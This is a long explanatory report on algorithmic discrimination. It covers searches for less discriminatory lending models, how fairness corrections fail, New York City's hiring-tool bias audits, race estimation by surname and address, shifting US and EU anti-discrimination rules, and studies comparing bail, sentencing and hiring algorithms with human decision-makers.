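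Black and colleagues argue that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy almost always exists, and that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for one. Different repayment rates between groups, which a company might cite in its defense, make a gap in approval rates necessary only for very accurate models. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another, equally large group would repay. A perfect model would have a gap of 20 points, and by Kamiran and Calders's formula, closing it would lower accuracy by 10 points. A model with no gap could therefore be right up to 90% of the time, so a model that is right 80% of the time doesn't need a gap to be that accurate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove a general version of this result in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, but they caution that the better model may not be easy to find.

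Their own search found modest improvements. They retrained models on random samples of the census data, picked the one out of 100 with the smallest gap, and checked it on new cases. For random forests, the gap fell by about 1 percentage point and accuracy rose slightly. For logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points, but accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On a much smaller German credit file, they found no significant improvement.

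Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, address the complaint that such a search could go on forever by giving developers a way to calculate when another model is unlikely to be worth training. In their tests on credit and housing data, each new model after about the first 60 improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Retraining alone therefore soon yields little, and a developer who wants a larger improvement has to change something else, such as the inputs.

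An independent monitor looked for less discriminatory versions of the online lender Upstart's model, which approved Black applicants less often than white ones. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor tried every possible subset of the model's inputs and found several such versions whose performance was within the margin of uncertainty of the original's. Upstart declined to adopt the recommended approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models." The two sides never agreed on how close an alternative's performance had to be to the original's.

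For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others involved in American lending. Lenders covered by fair-lending law routinely tested their models for discrimination, but how they searched for better ones varied widely.

### How corrections fail

A correction is fitted to a particular set of data and may stop working when the data change. Suppose a lender sets a lower threshold for recent immigrants because their short credit files lower the scores of reliable borrowers. If credit bureaus then begin to count rent payments, the immigrants' scores rise and the lower threshold becomes too generous. Something similar may have happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check, whose bias reversed direction in live use.

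Luck can also make a correction look better than it is. When a developer compares 100 models, the one with the smallest gap may just happen to suit the cases used for the comparison. In Laufer and colleagues' German dataset, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new cases only about 1% of the time, no better than picking a model at random. This is a good reason to test a correction on people whose data weren't used to choose it.

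Equal averages can hide unequal treatment of smaller groups. If a bank approves 70% of Black men and white women but 30% of Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size, its approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex. The bank could treat each combination of race and sex as a separate group, but small groups make corrections unstable. In Kansas, where about 11% of the people were Hispanic, results for Hispanic people varied much more over time than results for Black people. Choosing the best-performing model separately for each group made this worse, probably because a model can easily look good by chance on a small group.

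A correction can also equalize two groups by harming one and helping neither. If a model detects a disease in 90% of sick men and 70% of sick women, a hospital could equalize the rates by ignoring two of every nine sick men the model flags, without detecting the disease in any more women. Equalized odds has a version of this problem because, as Hardt and colleagues put it, the classifier must treat everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". They recommend adjusting thresholds only when better data are no longer an option.

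More accurate predictions don't always help the disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that its model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Correcting both errors would probably make loans cheaper for women and more expensive for Black borrowers.

### Correcting language models

Developers and users can correct a language model by training it further, giving it instructions, or editing its internal calculations. Instructions are the easiest to try, but they gave erratic results in the 2026 mortgage experiment and the 2025 résumé experiments. Editing worked much more reliably in the résumé experiments, which makes it the most promising of these methods for anyone with access to a model's internals.

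Some of the chat models that read the résumés already favoured women or Black candidates, and a careless search for a fairer model could make this over-correction worse. Suppose a developer subtracts women's selection rate from men's, and three models score 6, 1 and −8 percentage points. Choosing the lowest score would select the most unequal model, which favours women by 8 points. For their basic measure, Hays and colleagues assume that the protected group never comes out ahead, but they note that a developer can use the absolute size of the gap instead, which would select the model that scores 1.

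### Using race to correct for race

Group-specific thresholds are simple to apply but hard to defend under American law, since two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. Congress banned such thresholds for employment tests in 1991. Applying them also requires knowing each applicant's group, which many lenders are not allowed to ask about. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid what they called "reverse discrimination", so their methods use the protected attribute to prepare the training data but not to judge new applicants.

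Choosing among finished models keeps race even further from the individual decision. Black and colleagues argue that this practice should remain legal after the Supreme Court's ruling against affirmative action in college admissions. That case concerned the use of race in decisions about individual applicants, under a constitutional clause that doesn't directly bind private companies. They concede that training a model to equalize selection rates may be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Their distinction is reasonable, but an opponent could reply that a company picking a model for its racial results is still acting because of race.

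Some corrections avoid the problem by not using race. Texas guarantees places at its state-funded universities to students who finish in the top tenth of their high-school class. As Barocas and colleagues point out, this promotes racial diversity only because the schools are segregated. The rule relies on the same link between race and where people live that can lead a lender's model to reject applicants because of their address.

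## What have audit requirements and laws changed?

Regulators and courts have changed several systems by acting against individual organisations. Laws that require every company to check its software for bias have so far produced mostly paperwork, and some have not taken effect. Bostrom and Yudkowsky predicted that staff would defer to the program and nobody would be held responsible for its mistakes. A law can counter this by specifying who must check a program, as New York City has done, or by making someone liable for unequal results, an approach the US federal government is now trying to abandon.

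### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. They may use such a tool only if someone has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates.

According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), if a tool picks people, the auditor reports the share selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. For example, if a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule.

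Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that number, although rejected applicants could still sue under other laws.

An audit based on the median score can also understate the gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions, and one group's scores run a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 45% of that group and 55% of the other score above the median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it takes about 7.8% of the lower-scoring group and 12.2% of the other, a ratio of 0.64 that would not appear in the audit.

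Auditors may pool records from several employers, or use "test data" if there are too few real records. Some test data consisted of randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats real people. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports probably included results from the same analyses. Someone applying to one of these companies couldn't tell how much of the data came from that company's own applicants.

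### Who published, and what the audits showed

The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

Many of the employers that published no audit may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their tool. An employer that thinks its recruiters make the real decisions may conclude that it doesn't have to publish an audit. Employers with embarrassing audits have a particular reason to conclude this, so the published results probably look better than the unpublished ones would.

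Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Because each audit contains many ratios, this share can be high even when low ratios are rare. In an earlier and smaller collection that Gerchick and colleagues cite, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. If each audit had 20 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one below 0.8.

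Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it advanced them instead, the ratio would be about 1.27.

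Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case for each group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

The city has done little to enforce the law. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the responsible department enforced it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective". His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

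The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. If an employer says nothing, applicants often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

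### Estimating race from a name and an address

Employers can ask applicants about race, though many applicants don't answer. American lenders generally can't ask, except for mortgages, so an auditor often has to estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures:

chance of belonging to a group ∝ share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group who live in the neighbourhood

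Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 6 in 10,000 of its Black people. The odds that a resident with that surname is white rather than Black are 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 6, or 1 to 4, so the estimated chance that the person is Black rises from 40% to 80%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

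Mistakes in these estimates don't simply cancel out. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for loans, and their surnames give no clue to their race. Eighty percent of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and 80% of the white applicants live elsewhere. One lender judges people by race, refusing 30% of Black and 10% of white applicants wherever they live. Another judges by neighbourhood, refusing 40% of applicants from the mostly Black areas and 10% of the rest.

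| Gap in refusal rates, in percentage points | Lender that judges by race | Lender that judges by neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 | 18 |
| Auditor puts everyone in the likelier group | 12 | 30 |
| Auditor counts each person as 80% one group and 20% the other | 7.2 | 18 |

Assigning each applicant to the likelier group understates the first lender's gap because it mixes Black and white applicants together. It overstates the second lender's gap because the Black applicants this method misclassifies are the ones who live elsewhere and get more loans. Counting each applicant as a fraction of each group measures the second lender's gap exactly but misses most of the first lender's discrimination. This second method can therefore work well for finding redlining and badly for finding open prejudice, and the auditor usually doesn't know which she is looking for. Asking even a small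 sample of applicants for their race would help her find out.

### Duties that have not begun

The EU's AI Act is more ambitious than New York's law. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps against those biases. Developers must also design these systems so that a person can oversee them, and that person should know how easy it is to rely too much on a program's output.

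These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the National Law Review, the delay covers software for hiring, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices is in 2028. There is no evidence yet on whether the duties reduce bias, because they have not taken effect.

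The amendment to the EU AI Act may help auditors sooner. European data-protection law tightly restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, but the amendment widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. On 14 May 2026, before that law took effect, the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It requires transparency and documentation and gives people certain rights when software "materially influences" an important decision about them.

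Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

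Britain's plan for police face recognition is at an earlier stage. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office said it intended to introduce a law giving police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations when they use the technology. A new independent body would take over the existing watchdogs' work, with the power to monitor compliance and enforce standards. This could address the failure over the national database, where officials knew about the bias for more than a year without telling the regulator. That will depend on details the government has yet to settle, such as whether police must publish error rates for each group at the threshold they actually use.

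### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order can't repeal a statute, but it can stop federal agencies from enforcing one.

That September, the EEOC told its staff to close every investigation based only on disparate impact by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). People who had complained could still sue their employers, but they would have to pay for lawyers and gather the evidence themselves. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money without asking for public comment, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports. In January 2026, the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact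 rules (HUD, 2026).

The EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the four-fifths rule and, the same day, dropped its requirement that tens of thousands of companies report the makeup of their workforces, according to the Associated Press (2026). Local Law 144 uses those reports to define its racial groups, so New York may have to write its own list of groups.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in any kind of credit. Since 1977, those rules had said that a lender's practice could be unlawful because of its effects. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), deletes that language and states that the act doesn't cover disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change. The bureau reasoned that the act only forbids discriminating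 "on the basis of" race and other traits, and lacks the kind of phrase about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws.

The new rule has applied since 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are suing to overturn it, but they didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, and predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court.

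Disparate impact is still part of the employment statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it also applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The retreat therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and other borrowing that housing law doesn't cover, especially in states with weak laws of their own.

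### Hidden proxies and hidden quotas

Supporters of disparate impact argue that without it, the law can do little about a program that discriminates through proxies. Suppose the bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario issued credit cards instead of mortgages. It withholds race from the program, which learns to use addresses without anyone intending it to. Under the CFPB's new rule, a neutral fact such as an address is a problem only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a group. A rejected applicant would have to prove that intention, and the bank could defend itself by citing its decision to withhold race as evidence of good faith, which could defeat a federal claim.

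Critics argue that disparate impact rules push companies towards quotas. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, group B's selection rate was 77% of group A's. An employer could raise that above four-fifths by letting through two more people from group B, which is much cheaper than building a better tool. The CFPB quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that such rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". It also worries that lenders will avoid new models that could give more people credit, because they can't predict how the results will differ between groups.

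Disparate-impact law doesn't require equal results, though. Under the old lending rule, a lender could keep a practice that met a legitimate business need if no less harmful practice would serve that need equally well. An employer that let two people through because of their race would also be committing disparate treatment. Critics of the CFPB's rule pointed out that the bureau had given no examples of lenders doing anything like this. One commenter on the other side argued that there was no clear evidence that disparate impact had improved anyone's access to credit.

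The worry about quotas is most convincing when regulators rely on a fixed number like four-fifths. It is weaker when they ask whether the company could have used an equally good method that harmed fewer people, since the company can answer by comparing models. The argument about proxies is especially strong for machine learning, because a program can find a proxy that no person chose. A law that prohibits only intentional discrimination was designed for human decisions and hardly covers that case.

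### Where a legal duty changed a system

The clearest changes followed action against a particular organisation. St George's revised its admissions procedures after the Commission for Racial Equality investigated. Meta agreed in a settlement to numerical limits on uneven ad delivery, and outside researchers later confirmed that delivery had become more even. Detroit's police agreed to stop making arrests based on a face match alone. In each case, someone identified a specific fault and had the power to demand a specific remedy. The organisations could still be held responsible, although people had often been harmed for years before anyone accepted responsibility. The court in *Mobley v. Workday* has also accepted that a software vendor can be liable.

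New York's audits offer no comparable evidence. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. The reports often didn't identify the tool's version, so a change in its ratios could have come from improvements to the tool or just from a different set of applicants. The law may have led some vendors to fix their tools privately, but the published documents can't show whether it did.

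Lenders told Black and colleagues that they routinely tested their models for discrimination, which suggests that the threat of liability under fair-lending law had changed what companies did even without a lawsuit. But testing doesn't always lead to a fairer model. Upstart, for example, refused to adopt its monitor's recommendation.

Some lenders want to continue testing under the new rule, partly because housing and state laws still apply to them. They asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race for these tests. The bureau declined, saying the answer would be too detailed for a regulation. Lenders that continue will have to decide for themselves whether the estimates protect them from one kind of discrimination claim or expose them to another.

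## Are the algorithms more biased than the people they replace?

A biased program may still be fairer than the people who would otherwise decide. The program at St George's copied its selection panel's decisions, so scrapping it would only have sent applicants back to that panel. The results of studies comparing programs with people differ between bail, sentencing and hiring, and sometimes between two programs that make the same decision.

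### How much employers discriminate

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented job applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) describes the design. The economists sampled 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. They assigned education and work history at random, then monitored phone numbers and email addresses to see whom employers contacted.

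A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the fifth of companies with the largest gaps would account for about 45% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

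Some of this discrimination may have come from software. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers used automated tools to filter or rank candidates. But *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes an experiment in Boston and Chicago, from before such tools were common, in which résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names.

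These experiments show that employers discriminate, but not which applicants they discriminated against. A recruiter who has read a résumé can't read it afresh under a different name, but a tester can run it through a program again with only the name changed, and a developer can then change the program. Changing people is harder, and Li and colleagues note that there is little evidence that anti-bias training works in real organisations. This is the best argument for algorithms, but it depends on someone being able to run the test, which the plaintiffs suing Workday have not been able to do.

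### Judges and a program in New York

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, built a program to predict this from the records of 758,027 people arrested in the city between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those they released failed to appear in court.

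A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what he would have done if released. The researchers partly got around this problem because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The strict judge has in effect jailed ten people the lenient judge would have released. The court knows which of the lenient judge's 90 missed a court date, so the researchers could hypothetically jail the riskiest of them and count how many missed dates that would have prevented.

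Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points.

Replacing judges' decisions altogether would also mean releasing people the judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate how these people would have behaved, so they assumed it would have been like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the program would have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or could have cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without more missed dates.

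The judges may have seen something that wasn't in the records, such as a gang tattoo. So the researchers also tried the most extreme assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. Even then, missed court dates would have fallen by about 14%, or detention by about 18%.

Judges seem to have done worse than the program partly because they were inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another program to imitate the judges, without telling it who had come back to court, and it also did better than the judges. Such a program removes the effect of a judge's moods but keeps any prejudice the judge applies consistently. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes about risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

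The main program did not use race as an input, and it barely changed the racial makeup of the jail population. Minorities were 88.9% of the people judges jailed and 90.1% of those the program would have jailed. When the researchers capped the numbers of Black and Hispanic people in jail at the judges' levels, nearly all of the improvement remained. A tighter cap reduced the minority share while still reducing missed court dates. The often-quoted claim that the algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparity therefore depends on an explicit racial cap, which American courts might not accept.

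### Measuring discrimination when outcomes are missing

The makeup of the jail population doesn't show whether a program treats equally risky people alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, tested this in a similar program, using 595,186 New York cases. They counted both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct.

Comparing equally risky people requires knowing what share of defendants of each race would misbehave if everyone were released. No judge releases everyone, but the pattern across judges gives an estimate. Suppose that 28% of defendants misbehave when a judge releases 70% of them, 31% when another judge releases 80%, and 34% when a third releases 90%. If that trend continues, 37% would misbehave if a judge released everyone. For the real judges, this method gave estimates of about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black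 defendants.

The economists used the same method to estimate the share of all defendants who would misbehave and whom the program would nevertheless release. Dividing this by the share who would misbehave gives the program's false negative rate:

- white defendants: 0.226 ÷ 0.346 = 65%
- Black defendants: 0.213 ÷ 0.436 = 49%

On average, the program recommended release about 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The gap was only about 2 or 3 points among defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, so most of the inequality came from the program's greater leniency toward white defendants who would have committed misconduct if released.

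Judges discriminated too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in judges' release rates to unequal treatment of equally risky people. In a summary of the study, the researchers say that 87% of judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black ones. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, so unequal treatment accounted for about 5 points of the 7.2-point gap. By this measure, the program was more biased than the judges.

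The measure is a version of equal error rates, so anyone who sided with the developer of COMPAS could reject it. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), the economists also showed how to remove the gap. They started with a conventional risk score that ran 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They estimated how much each input, such as past convictions, differed between these two groups, and subtracted the difference. If Black defendants had on average 0.4 more convictions than white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, their method would subtract 0.4 from each Black defendant's count.

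This removed the gap. The squared error of the predictions also fell by 12.1%, because the new program corrected for the missing outcomes of people in jail. No one could adjust a judge so precisely. However, the correction uses each defendant's race, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that it may count as disparate treatment.

### Interviewing unfamiliar candidates

A company that interviews only the kinds of people it has hired before learns nothing about other kinds of applicants. Li and colleagues designed a program to avoid this problem and tested it on past applicants for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company.

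An ordinary program ranks candidates by their predicted chance of being hired. The exploring program adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the company has interviewed 400 people like Ann and hired 20% of them, and has interviewed 25 people like Beth and hired 16%. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points for Ann and 15 for Beth. Ann's chance could be as high as 24% and Beth's as high as 31%, so the exploring program selects Beth for an interview. If people like Beth keep failing the interview, the margin shrinks and the program stops favouring them.

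| Who chooses the interviewees | Share who are Black or Hispanic | Share whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary program | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% |

Both programs picked better candidates than the recruiters did, but the ordinary one would have more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring program increased that share even when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and sex from it. Li and colleagues conclude that increasing diversity need not reduce quality. That is true in comparison with the recruiters, but the exploring program produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary one, which a company that needs to hire quickly might not accept.

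The hiring rates are partly estimates, because the company had never interviewed many of the people the programs chose. "Quality" here means that the company's interviewers wanted the candidate and the candidate accepted, so if those interviewers were prejudiced, both programs would have learned from their prejudice.

### What judges do with a score

Kleinberg and colleagues said that only a pilot could show what a program would do in a real court, because judges can ignore it. Judges in Kentucky, for example, received a label of low, moderate or high risk based on a 12-question points table. In the months before June 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail, according to Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides*. A new law then recommended that judges not require money bail in these cases. If every judge had followed the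 recommendation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

The recommendation had a larger effect on bail. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated that it made judges 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to set no money bail. The effect on releases was probably smaller because some defendants would have paid their bail anyway. The risk formula hadn't changed, so Albright suggests that judges became more lenient because they could now share the blame with the legislature if something went wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had expected officials to use machines to deflect blame, and here that seems to have kept some people out of jail.

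Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. The finding deserves some caution because Albright (2025), a revision that estimates the recommendation's effect at 30–40% for borderline cases, does not list this racial difference among its main findings.

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just on either side of the cut-off. Those who scored just low enough to be recommended for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. But fewer than half of the people recommended for leniency avoided jail or prison, and the study found no reliable evidence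 that reoffending fell. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable reduction in incarceration.

Judges often overrode high scores for young defendants, whom they traditionally consider less to blame. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so a researcher who assumes that judges care only about risk will mistake this leniency for bad prediction. Some of the apparent mistakes in New York may have the same explanation.

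The scores had no clear effect on racial disparities across Virginia, though the estimates can't rule out a moderate increase. Disparities increased in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes another experiment, which gave judges invented cases. Adding a risk estimate lowered the chance of a prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poor defendants. An auditor who examined only the risk estimates would miss such effects.

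### One mistake at many employers

Someone whom one prejudiced recruiter rejects can apply elsewhere. This may not help if the other employers use the same program.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of the qualified applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about six in a million qualified members of group B will be rejected by all ten, and even fewer of group A. But if all ten use one program with the same settings and requirements, they will all reject the same 20% of qualified applicants in group A and the same 30% in group B. Each employer's error rate is the same as before, so auditing the employers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

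Real recruiters' mistakes are related, because many recruiters share the same prejudices. But Kline, Rose and Walters found large differences between companies, which give applicants some chance of a fairer reading elsewhere. Employers that share a vendor can also reach different decisions. Workday says its customers choose which features to switch on, and they are hiring for different jobs. But employers with different vendors could get the same mistakes if both vendors use the same language model. One advantage of a shared program is that the vendor can fix a fault for every customer at once.

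### Different answers for different decisions

In bail decisions, a program could probably predict better than judges and be fairer, but only if its designers correct for race. An uncorrected program could make New York's courts less equal. The case for using a program is weaker in sentencing, where judges consider blame as well as risk, and where Virginia's scores brought no measurable benefit.

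Employers' own record is poor enough that a good program could easily improve on it. But a program that looks for the people a company already hires also gets better results than recruiters do, and the risk is that the company will buy that one. In lending, online applications seem to have removed discrimination from approvals but not from prices, so borrowers gained something.

In Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot, which journalists described in 2025, the corrected model ended up with the same biases in actual use as the caseworkers, against women and Dutch nationals. Neither was clearly fairer, which the city knew only because it had tested its caseworkers as well as the model.
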